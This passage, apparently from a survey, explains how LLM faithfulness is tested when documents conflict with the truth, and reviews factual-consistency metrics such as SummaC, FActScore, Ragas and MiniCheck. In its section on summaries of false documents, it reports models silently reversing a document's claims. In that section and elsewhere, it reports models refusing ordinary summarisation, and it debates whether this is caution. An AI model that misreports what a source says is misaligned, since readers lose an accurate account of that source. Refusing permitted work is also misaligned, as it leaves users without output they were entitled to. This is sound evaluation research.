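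Search makes distracting passages more likely. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a search system ranked highest were also the most distracting, and that adding a second ranking step made the top few even more distracting. Apparently, the same appearance of relevance that gets a passage retrieved can also mislead the model.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) compares misleading and contradictory passages directly. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions has a correct passage and two bad ones that point to the same wrong answer. For a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, the misleading passage correctly gives the rate for 2016, which is out of scope, while the contradictory passage gives the 2016 rate as the rate for 2015. The options include "Insufficient information", and the prompt doesn't tell the model how to use the passages.

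They tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where a model had it. For questions that each model answered correctly without any passage, these are the average rates at which it chose the wrong answer that the bad passage pointed to:

| Passages supplied | Out-of-scope passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Bad passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
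| Bad passage and correct passage | 0.9% | 21.0% |

The 29.3% is easier to interpret than the 75.4%. Giving the 2016 wage for 2015 is a mistake under all four policies. Even a model that follows its document would not give that answer, because the document doesn't support it. OLMo-2-13B made this mistake 72.8% of the time, and the other five models averaged 20.6%. But a model that follows its document should choose the false passage's answer, so the 75.4% doesn't necessarily count mistakes.

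The order of the passages also mattered. Models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came before the correct one, and 3.9% of the time when it came after. No sensible policy would depend on the order of the passages, so this also looks like real fragility.

Out-of-scope passages mislead models partly because models often fail to detect the mismatch. In a separate task, models correctly classified only 62.4% of these passages as inapplicable. Even when a model classified a passage correctly, it had chosen the misleading answer 20.3% of the time in the main test.

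Wang and colleagues then told the models to use only applicable passages, not to correct them from memory, and to decline if the applicable evidence was missing or contradictory. This fixes the policy, so each set of passages now has a required response:

| Passages supplied | Required response | Rate before the instruction | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | decline | 12.2% | 77.9% |
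| False only | the false answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| False and correct | decline | 1.7% | 44.5% |
| Correct only | the correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |

With only the out-of-scope passage, the share of true answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. A tester who marked answers against the truth would count that as a severe failure, even though the models were now following their instructions far more often. With only the correct passage, where truth and instruction agree, the new prompt made the models a little worse. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, misled answers and refusals separately, which would let readers apply their own policy.

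### The case for pointing out the conflict

If the model doesn't know which source the user wants it to follow, it could mention that the sources disagree. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* with the example of a user who unknowingly supplies a faulty document. If the model answers from the document without mentioning the disagreement, it passes the error on. An equally silent answer from its own knowledge may be right, but the user never learns that the document is wrong and may use it again.

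They tested five models on health, psychology and economics, using questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote a document arguing for a wrong answer. In one health example, a man has a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. He needs fluid drained from around his heart, but the document recommends draining the space around his lungs. The user asks for help adding this advice to either personal study notes or an emergency department's official protocol.

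Luo and colleagues used an LLM judge to score six things: whether the model did the task, flagged the conflict, corrected the claim, offered an alternative if it refused, made clear what came from the document, and let readers check the claim themselves.

The models also took a simpler multiple-choice test, in which they had to justify their answers in a few sentences. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep their original answer, but they sometimes chose the document's answer anyway. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the justification, where the user would see it.

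In the realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 usually did what the user asked and corrected the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the stakes were high. A hospital might prefer a refusal because it leaves no text that someone could paste into a protocol by mistake, while a student might find corrected notes more useful. Luo and colleagues expected a careful model to comply less and flag more as the risk grew, but none of the five models did so consistently.

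Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible. This is worrying because users are also more likely to miss subtle errors. But the same five models assigned the plausibility scores, and the top score meant that a document agreed with established knowledge. A model that finds no errors in a document is unlikely to flag it, but that doesn't explain why the models found no errors when they had answered the underlying question correctly.

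Flagging has drawbacks too. The models sometimes reported a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer, although some of those documents may have contained errors. If a system added a warning to every accurate document, users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

### Summaries of documents that are wrong

Summarisation seems to settle in advance which source the output should follow, because the summary must be based on the document. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still follow the document when it is false. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. The documents in each pair are identical except for the central claim, which is true in one and false in the other. Each document presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions.

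Some pairs concern health misinformation, scientific misinformation or social bias, which the researchers group as safety topics. Others concern ordinary facts and mathematics. A third group concerns contested matters, such as moral and political questions, on which a model should have no firm answer of its own.

An LLM judge sorted the summaries into eight kinds. It counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The other kinds were softening the claim, labelling it false, adding a correction, treating the document as fiction, refusing, and silently reversing the claim. The main measure is

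faithfulness gap = faithful share for true documents − faithful share for false documents

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 models, counting versions from different stages of training separately. Given a plain request for a summary, every model had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Nearly all the summaries on contested subjects were faithful, so the gap seems to depend on the model having a firm answer of its own.

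Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and summarised only 66.7% of the false documents faithfully. But its usual failure on safety topics was to refuse, which it did 46.6% of the time. It silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of those summaries. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed 46.9% after direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, up from 6.2% before it. Tulu's gap was similar to Claude's, at 31.2 points, so the gap alone does not distinguish refusals from silent reversals. The difference matters because a reader can see a refusal and look at the document instead, while a reader of a reversed summary has no reason to look.

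It's fair to call this a breach of the task, because the user asked what the document claims, perhaps to check facts, prepare a legal case or record a patient's own account. Zahraei and colleagues apply their standard only to requests like these, and they don't object to a model intervening when someone asks whether to drink bleach.

The other reading is that the model is refusing to spread a falsehood. People pass summaries around without the original, so one saying that a large study has confirmed a dangerous cure could do harm the user never intended. On this view, refusing or softening the claim is responsible behaviour, and the faithfulness gap partly measures good judgement.

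A summary that silently reverses a document's claim is hard to defend on either reading. If the document claims that a treatment works and the summary says the study found it doesn't work, the medical advice may be better, but the statement about the study is false. The reader also loses the chance to learn that someone is circulating a bad document.

One experiment weakens the protective reading for many of the models. Zahraei and colleagues replaced the summary with a forced choice among three labels for how a statement relates to the document. A label such as "supported" spreads no misinformation, so a model trying only to prevent harm could answer accurately. Yet the average gap on safety topics across the 19 open models was 33.0 points. At least some of the time, these models seem to confuse what a document claims with what is true.

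Safety training explains part of the gap. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data, its faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points. The overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because the model became slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics. Retraining the model on preference pairs that favored faithful summaries of false documents roughly halved the gap, from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

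The documents in this test are unusually assertive, which probably affects how models respond. Seven models also summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With a plain request, 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful by the same standard, but silent reversal almost disappeared, with two cases in 4,592 responses across two kinds of prompt. The most common fault was softening, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims". This is arguably not a fault in a summary of somebody's post, since a careful human might also write "The author claims that garlic cures flu".

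A summary would largely satisfy both readings if it reported the claim as written and noted in a separate line that the claim contradicts established evidence. Zahraei and colleagues already count this as faithful, and Gemma-3 27B did it for 24.4% of the false documents on safety topics.

Stricter instructions can stop a model from adding disclaimers. When the prompt told models to be faithful and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own, most improved. But Gemma-3 12B had been relying on disclaimers, which the prompt banned, and its faithfulness on one group of safety topics fell by 26.3 points.

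A marker using the faithfulness criterion that Valjakka and colleagues describe would also have to fail the summary just for including a note that the document is wrong, because the document doesn't support that note.

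## How factual-consistency metrics work and what they add

The faithfulness criterion is strict about such notes, but its big practical advantage is that a marker can apply it without a reference answer. To check a summary of the bridge report, the marker needs only the summary and the report, whichever facts the model included and however it worded them.

Factual-consistency metrics automate this check. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve metrics, defines a text as consistent if all its factual information agrees with the source, even if the source is wrong. It uses this definition because judgements about the real world depend on what the judge knows and believes, whereas the source is fixed. Opinions and small talk don't count as factual information.

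### Comparing sentences

Early metrics used entailment models, which estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. At first, they hardly worked. In one test, entailment models classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their documents and were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to length. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, and researchers were giving them whole documents. SummaC instead splits the document into M sentences and the summary into N sentences, and runs the model on every pair. Let E_ij be the probability that summary sentence j follows from document sentence i. These are the values for one of their examples:

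| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough, and then takes the average:

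score = (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

Nothing in the document supports the third summary sentence. Without that sentence, the score would be 0.985. When given the full document and the full summary, the model failed to detect the unsupported sentence and assigned a probability of 0.91 that the summary followed from the document.

The method tends to score summaries wrongly when they combine facts from different sentences. Suppose the bridge report gives the cost of repairing a cracked support as $1.2 million in one sentence and the cost of repairing rusty railings as $0.8 million in another. A summary that gives the total repair cost as $2 million is correct, but it gets a low score because neither sentence supports it alone.

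Averaging causes the opposite error. If nine sentences of a summary score 0.98 and the tenth scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89. *TRUE* suggests using the lowest sentence score instead, although this rejects more good texts.

### Asking questions about the summary

Another way to compare two texts is to ask both of them the same questions. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a metric on the idea that a consistent summary and its source should give similar answers. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compared different ways of doing each step and settled on this procedure:

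1. Pick out the noun phrases in the summary.
2. For each phrase, have a model write a question that the phrase answers.
3. Discard questions that a second model can't answer from the summary itself, since these are probably badly written.
4. Answer the remaining questions from the document.
5. Score how well each pair of answers matches, with 0 if the document seems to contain no answer, and take the average.

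For K questions, with s_k as the summary's answer and d_k as the document's, the score is

score = (1/K) Σ_k match(s_k, d_k)

In their toy example, the document says that the Knicks beat the Rockets, but the summary says that they beat the Bucks. The metric uses the phrase "the Bucks" to generate the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" The document's answer is "the Rockets", which scores only 0.20 as a match for "the Bucks". The tester can also see which phrase is wrong, which would not be possible with a single entailment score for a long sentence.

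A common weak point is the step that checks whether the document answers the question. In one example, the summary of a news story about the rock group Twisted Sister's last tour correctly said that the band would perform two shows. The question was "Who will perform two shows?" The model labelled it unanswerable from the story, so the correct summary scored 0. When the researchers made the model answer, it gave "Twisted Sister", which scored 0.80.

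The rule that produced this mistake is still useful. When Fabbri and colleagues removed both this rule and the filter in step 3, the metric's accuracy at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones fell from 77.5% to 67.4%.

Question-based metrics can also miss an error that affects only one answer. In an example from *TRUE*, a news text said that police had questioned the French politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated version changed this to claims that she had worked illegally. A metric similar to QAFactEval still gave the generated version a high score because most of the questions had the same answers in both texts.

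Entailment and question-based metrics make different mistakes, so combining them helps. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best single metric in *TRUE* averaged 81.5, and an average of three metrics reached 86.0. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) use this idea for training in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They score pairs of summaries with two weak metrics, one a version of SummaC, and train only on pairs where both metrics score the same summary higher.

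### Counting supported claims

A sentence is often too large a unit to mark as right or wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and counted how many of these the source supported. If A is the list of claims in an output, the score is

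claim support = (number of claims in A that the source supports) / (number of claims in A)

FActScore asked models for biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those from Perplexity's search-based system. People checked the claims, which cost about $4 per biography. For larger runs, an automated version retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false.

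The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), the open-source version, keeps all three. Biographies and Wikipedia satisfy them fairly well. The bridge report doesn't fit the second assumption well, because a mistake about whether the bridge is safe matters much more than a mistake about the railings.

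A typical error is to look for support in the wrong place. One biography said that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. The human checker marked the claim as unsupported, although Wikipedia states it on the newspaper's page rather than on his.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, adapted claim counting to retrieval-augmented answers. A language model reads the question and the answer and turns the answer into a set of statements, S. Seeing the question matters for short answers, because "sixteen weeks" is not a claim until the question shows that it refers to parental leave. The model then decides whether each statement follows from the retrieved passages. If V is the set that does, then

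faithfulness = |V| / |S|

The Ragas faithfulness score is the claim-support formula with the passages as the source. Ragas was built on GPT-3.5, but its method has stayed in use longer than that model. *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and testing RAG systems, includes the same score. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) also splits summaries into single facts and has a language model look for each one in the conversation. It separately matches the summaries against a list of key facts, because claim support can't detect omissions.

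### Small trained verifiers

Checking every claim separately takes a lot of computation. A FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) reduces the computation by training a small model to check a whole sentence at once.

The difficulty was finding training examples with realistic errors. One of the two methods starts with a claim written by a person and works backwards. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, then writes a document that includes the information from all of these sentences and so supports the claim. GPT-4 then writes a new version without one of the sentences. If a check confirms that the missing information isn't available elsewhere, this version is used as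 a document that doesn't support the claim. The two documents are nearly the same, so the small model has to learn to check every fact and to combine sentences, which SummaC does badly.

MiniCheck takes a document D and a sentence c, and returns M(D, c), which is 1 if the document supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. With several documents, the rule is

supported(c) = max_j M(D_j, c)

so one supporting document is enough. This rule will wrongly reject a sentence that needs two documents. If one handbook passage gives senior staff "extended leave" and another defines extended leave as sixteen weeks, neither passage alone supports the answer that senior staff get sixteen weeks. Putting both passages into one document would solve that. The model also returns no explanation, so a tester who gets a 0 for a long sentence has to find the unsupported part.

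To compare checkers, *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combined ten existing datasets and now has eleven. Each item is a claim, one or more documents, and a human label for whether the documents support the claim. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%, however rare the unsupported claims are. These are the averages on the original ten datasets:

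| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 66.5% |
| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |
| nimble-v4-max | 78.4% |
| GauntletScore | 78.7% |

MiniCheck scored nearly as high as GPT-4, and running the whole test cost about $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Splitting sentences into claims before checking them made almost no difference to GPT-4's score and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points. Splitting isn't necessary for detecting an error, but it still helps locate the error within a sentence.

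The last two rows come from November 2026. Nimble-v4-max is a model that answers closed questions with a probability instead of writing text, and models of this kind hold the top five places on the public leaderboard. GauntletScore, a commercial system, asks two or three models questions about each part of a claim and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the system, report in *GauntletScore* (2026) that it scored 79.51% on all eleven datasets, against 79.45% for nimble-v4-max. They give a margin of error of about one point either way, so this is a tie. Much smaller models score nearly as well. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which has one billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before each verdict, reached 78.1% on the same datasets.

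GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones, an average close to 80% that still leaves many mistakes. Among the news summaries from one dataset, it detected only 33 of the 57 that contained an unsupported claim, and one of its component models detected 21 when used alone.

### Scoring the bridge summaries

Suppose a perfect checker existed. A tester could then use claim support to see what an added message does to a summary. In this made-up case, the user complains that the school bus is already late most mornings, and later asks for a summary of the bridge report. The model writes one summary without the message in its input and two with it. Each contains five claims:

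| Claim | Does the report support it? | Without message | With message, first summary | With message, second summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One support is cracked | yes | ✓ | ✓ | |
| The bridge will close for eight weeks | yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Repairs will cost $2 million | yes | ✓ | | |
| The railings are rusty | yes | ✓ | | |
| Buses will take a detour | yes | | ✓ | ✓ |
| The detour adds fifteen minutes | yes | | ✓ | ✓ |
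| The bridge will reopen in September | no | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The school bus is already late most mornings | no | | | ✓ |
| Claim support | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The summary written without the message has four supported claims out of five, so it scores 0.8. The model made up the September date, which is unrelated to the message.

The first summary written with the message replaces the cost and the railings with two claims about the detour. This changes the emphasis, but the report supports both new claims and the score stays at 0.8. A word-overlap score that used the original summary as the reference would have fallen.

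The second summary includes a claim from the message. The claim may well be true, but it isn't in the report, and a reader would think the inspectors had said it. The score falls to 0.6. This improves on the tests that compare outputs with each other, which would show a change in both summaries but not that only one had added an unsupported claim.

The tester doesn't need a reference summary for this, but scores vary between samples even when the input stays the same. The tester therefore still has to compare average scores over repeated samples with and without the message.

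The result also depends on leaving the message out of the source. If the checker received the whole conversation, it would find support for the late bus, and the second summary would score 0.8 like the others. This mistake is easy to make in an automated test because the whole conversation is the model's input.

### Choosing the source

The right source to check against depends on the task. The checker should compare a summary with the document it summarises. For a RAG answer, it needs the retrieved passages and the question, because an accurate statement about holiday pay doesn't help someone who asked about parental leave. For an answer written without documents, such as the one about the Roman Republic, it needs outside evidence.

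Scores are meaningless if the checker compares the answer with the wrong source. Wikipedia doesn't contain the employer's leave policy, so a checker that relied on Wikipedia would reject "sixteen weeks" even if the handbook gives that figure. And if the search step fetched last year's handbook, an answer with last year's figure would get a perfect faithfulness score. *ragR* therefore scores the retrieved passages separately, for relevance and for whether they contain what a good answer needs. These scores help a developer tell whether the search or the writing went wrong.

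Outside evidence such as an encyclopaedia can settle when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, but not why the Republic fell, because historians disagree about that. Min and colleagues say their score doesn't apply to such debatable claims, or to sources that often conflict.

When sources do conflict, choosing one for the checker also chooses a policy. Take the article with the misprinted year for the first Ebola vaccine, and suppose the checker can use the article, the FDA's own records, or both, with support from either one being enough:

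| Answer | Score against the article | Score against FDA records | Score against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The FDA approved it in 2017" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The FDA approved it in 2019" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The article says 2017, but the FDA approved it in 2019" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| "I can't give a reliable date" | none | none | none |

Scoring against the article rewards a model that follows the document, while scoring against the records rewards one that uses correct knowledge of its own. A checker given both accepts every answer that gives a date, so it doesn't reward a model for pointing out the conflict. A tester who wants models to report conflicts has to check for that directly.

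The refusal makes no claim about the date, so scoring it would mean dividing by zero. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, so a model can raise its score by refusing to answer hard questions. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims per answer alongside the score.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, show how much a model's ranking can depend on the source. They scored the same models on separate tests of long answers from a supplied document, short answers from memory, and short answers found by searching the web:

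| Model | Supplied document | Own knowledge | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

The questions differ between the tests, so scores can be compared fairly only within a column. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash was far ahead of o3 with a supplied document and far behind it without one. Calling either model "more factual" therefore means little without saying whether it was given a document. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* makes the same distinction for checkers, covering whether a document supports a claim but not whether models answer correctly from memory.

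The document test in FACTS also avoids the ambiguity of many conflict experiments, because its prompts specify which source the model may use. One prompt includes the instruction to use "only the information provided in the context", so a model that adds outside knowledge has broken an instruction.

### Does the output fit the request?

A model could get full marks for claim support by copying a random paragraph of the bridge report, so most evaluation methods also check whether the output responds to the request. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, judges in the FACTS document test first decide whether a response properly addresses the request, and only then whether the document supports it.

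Ragas does this with a calculation. A language model reads only the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. The score is the average similarity between these questions and the real one:

answer relevance = (1/n) Σ_i sim(q, q_i)

Here q is the user's question, q_i is one of the generated questions, and the similarity is computed from their embeddings. If a user asks how much parental leave they get and the answer is about holiday pay, the generated questions will be about holiday pay and the score will be low. The score does not measure whether the answer is true. Es and colleagues found that this score agreed with people's preferences 78% of the time, compared with 95% for faithfulness. The faithfulness comparison was easy, though, because it was between answers written with and without the source.

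This method can't reliably detect task re-interpretation, because a low score shows only that the output has moved away from the literal request. Given the bridge summary that concentrates on the detour, the model might write "How will the bridge closure affect buses?", which isn't much like "Summarise this report", so the score would be low. It would be just as low if the user did want to know about the buses and the model that wrote the summary had understood that correctly.

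Human raters can take the user's purpose into account, but they have to decide what it was. The FActScore raters could label a claim irrelevant to the request. For Perplexity's system, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% were "not supported" and 14.8% were "irrelevant". The rest were refusals. The published score of 71.5% counts irrelevant claims as failures, and leaving them out would raise it to about 85%.

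Irrelevant material in a biography is usually obvious, and Perplexity's system often copied search results that had little to do with the person. But with the bridge report, whether the fifteen-minute delay is relevant depends on what the rater thinks the user wants.

Claim support avoids this judgement by ignoring the request, so it can't show how the model interpreted the task. Mentioning the detour gets the same score whether the model interpreted the request as a question about transport or was writing a general summary and was influenced by the earlier talk of buses.

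## Where factual-consistency metrics mislead

Claim support doesn't depend on the request, so it also doesn't measure how much information a summary gives the reader. A summary of the bridge report that says only "One support is cracked" scores a perfect 1, because the report supports its single claim. If an added email made the model cautious enough to write only that sentence, a test based on claim support would show an improvement.

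### Saying very little

To catch omissions, the tester needs a list of the facts that the output should contain:

coverage = (facts on the list that the output states correctly) / (facts on the list)

Claim support measures precision and coverage measures recall, so F1 combines them as it did for ambiguous questions.

Suppose the list has the six supported facts from the earlier bridge example: the cracked support, the eight-week closure, the $2 million cost, the rusty railings, the bus detour and the fifteen minutes it adds. The one-line summary covers one of the six, so its F1 is only 0.29.

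The summary written without the school bus message covers four of the facts and invents a reopening date. The first summary written with the message also covers four and invents the same date, but it has the detour and the delay in place of the cost and the railings. Both have a claim support of 0.8, a coverage of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73. With a different list, the scores are no longer equal:

| Facts on the list | F1 without the message | F1 with the message |
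|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Crack, closure, cost, railings | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Closure, detour, extra time | 0.47 | 0.89 |

A tester would report that the message did serious harm if they thought the user wanted a general summary, but that it made a large improvement if they thought the user wanted transport news.

In a few fields, the facts themselves are easy to list. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used Formula 1 motor racing, where public timing data record every pit stop and tyre change. Fixed rules turn the data into a list of facts for each question. For a question about one driver's tyre strategy, the list contains the number of stops, the laps on which they happened, the tyre changes and the finishing position. Six models received the data and explained such decisions in three languages. These are the results in Portuguese:

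| Model | Claims per answer | Claim support | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.4 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.3 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Grok has the highest claim support but the lowest F1, and the reverse is true of Claude. But Grok doesn't always leave so much out. In English, its coverage was 0.838 and its F1 was the best of the six.

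To test whether coverage was low because the original prompt hadn't asked for thoroughness, Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that the original prompt didn't cause the low coverage.

It is odd that asking a model for every fact should make it leave out most of them. The paper also describes a scoring fault that can lower coverage. When the claim-extraction service was overloaded, failed extractions counted as zero, which reversed a ranking until Santillana rescored the answers. If coverage collapses, it makes sense to check first that the scorer was working.

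Even with a complete list of facts, the checker can miss errors because it extracts only certain kinds of claim. One model generated the claims that a driver's teammate was Verstappen and that the move had swung a title fight. Neither was in its input data, but the checker doesn't extract either kind, so the answer got a perfect score.

Refusals can also pass for faithfulness. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into long stretches of Balzac's fiction and asked models 30 questions about each text. Some questions had answers in the text. Others tested faithfulness, which here meant recognising that the text didn't contain the answer. A stricter version of the prompt told models to reply "Not mentioned" in such cases and added "Don't make it up." These are the results for ChatGPT-5-mini with the longest input it accepts, 272,000 tokens:

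| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 73% | 90% |
| Finding stated facts | 89% | 72% |
| Drawing inferences | 88% | 68% |

The strict prompt seems to have made the model refuse more often, whether or not the input contained the answer. Under this prompt, the model averaged 89.8% for faithfulness across all input lengths and found an average of 90.3% of the stated facts. At the greatest length, faithfulness was still 90%, but the model found only 72% of the facts, so a test of long inputs that reported only faithfulness would have shown no effect.

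In one condition, most of the facts were near the middle of the text. ChatGPT-5-mini found none of them and scored 100% for faithfulness, though each of these figures comes from only ten questions. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking" and recommend reading the score together with the share of facts found. Stricter prompts don't always reduce that share so much. With one, DeepSeek-V3.2's success at finding facts fell only from 99% to 97%, while its faithfulness rose from 84% to 86.9%.

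Systems that delete doubtful claims can return an empty answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that scores each claim in an answer and removes those below a threshold. The designer sets the threshold so that every remaining claim is true in a chosen share of answers, such as 90%. By convention, an empty answer counts as true.

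Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers still contain a claim, how many of those are entirely true, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. The last measure also works for biographies, because it doesn't need a single correct answer. When the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the method no longer reached its target. Setting the threshold with similar false claims allowed it to reach the target again, but left many more answers with no claims.

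### Missing the damage

Some metrics barely react when an answer gets worse. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) measured this by taking 100 questions people had typed into Google, paraphrasing the reference answers, and having a language model add errors in four rounds. One answer says the Declaration of Independence was adopted on July 4, 1776. The first round changes the date to August 5. By the fourth, the answer gives the year as 1781 and says the colonies won their independence from Spain.

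A good metric should give a lower score after each round. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score fell exactly in line with the damage:

| Method | Correlation with damage | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas claim comparison, GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splits claims, small entailment model checks them | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Prometheus 7B as judge | −0.62 | −0.70 |

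The Ragas measure in this test compares an answer's claims with those in a reference answer, so it isn't the faithfulness score described earlier. The two Llama rows make the fairest comparison because they use the same model. It tracked the damage better when it only split the text into claims than when it assigned the score itself.

The test favours claim counting, because each round of damage changes more facts. A judge that gives a very low mark as soon as the date of independence is wrong, and hardly lowers it after that, would have a weak correlation, even though many readers would agree with its marks. The judges were also open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the experiments date from 2025, so newer judges may do better.

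Gharsallah and colleagues cite earlier work in which empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores given by MiniCheck and a similar checker. They didn't test for themselves whether edits that preserve the facts change a metric's scores.

Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, tested for both problems with summaries of 200 scientific papers. They first added up to five sentences from unrelated papers to the summaries, one at a time. One common version of ROUGE, the word-overlap score, fell at every step. Llama-3.3-70B's marks for relevance and consistency hardly changed (correlations of −0.10 and −0.13), and its marks for informativeness rose (+0.85). The FActScore method did better, with correlations of −0.60 using Llama and −0.40 using Prometheus.

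Checklists don't fully solve this problem. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu) tested HealthBench and WildBench, two benchmarks in which a judge marks long answers against a list of criteria. Scores fell sharply when the researchers negated sentences, but when they added irrelevant material, they often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%. This is a serious weakness for robustness tests, because one of the main faults they look for is irrelevant material carried over from the context into the answer.

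Cachola and colleagues also used a model to lengthen or shorten the summaries without changing their content. FActScore changed by more than 5% in both cases, with either judge, and so did ROUGE. If the rewriting accidentally changed some facts, part of the change in FActScore was justified.

The published correlations for this test look more alarming than they should. Nearly all are exactly 1, 0 or −1, as we would expect if each compared only two versions of a summary. With two versions, even a tiny change in the score gives a correlation of 1 or −1.

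Llama's relevance scores stayed stable when the length changed, but also when the summary contained off-topic sentences. A metric that responds to very little will pass stability tests even if it misses such flaws. Testers can check for this before an experiment by running the metric on some outputs with known errors and some with harmless rewordings.

In a separate experiment, 20 volunteers asked questions from their own work and compared pairs of summaries written for them. No metric agreed with their choices much more often than chance, and the best scored 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures that took the reader's background into account did no better. The comparison put metrics like ROUGE at a disadvantage, because Cachola and colleagues had no reference summaries and used the papers' titles instead. Even so, a tester could not use any of these scores to predict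 whether the person worried about school buses would prefer the summary with the detour.

### Judges that mark from memory

One document in the tests by Sun and colleagues says that most sudden toothaches are easy to treat at home. It recommends honey with vinegar, sandpaper for the decayed part of the tooth, and a few drops of motor oil. The question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the expected answer, based on the document, was yes.

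The tested model repeated the document's claim about home treatment and most of its advice. GPT-4o, the judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. That would be a sensible reaction to a patient's question, but the judge's instructions were to assume that the answer key was right and not to check facts.

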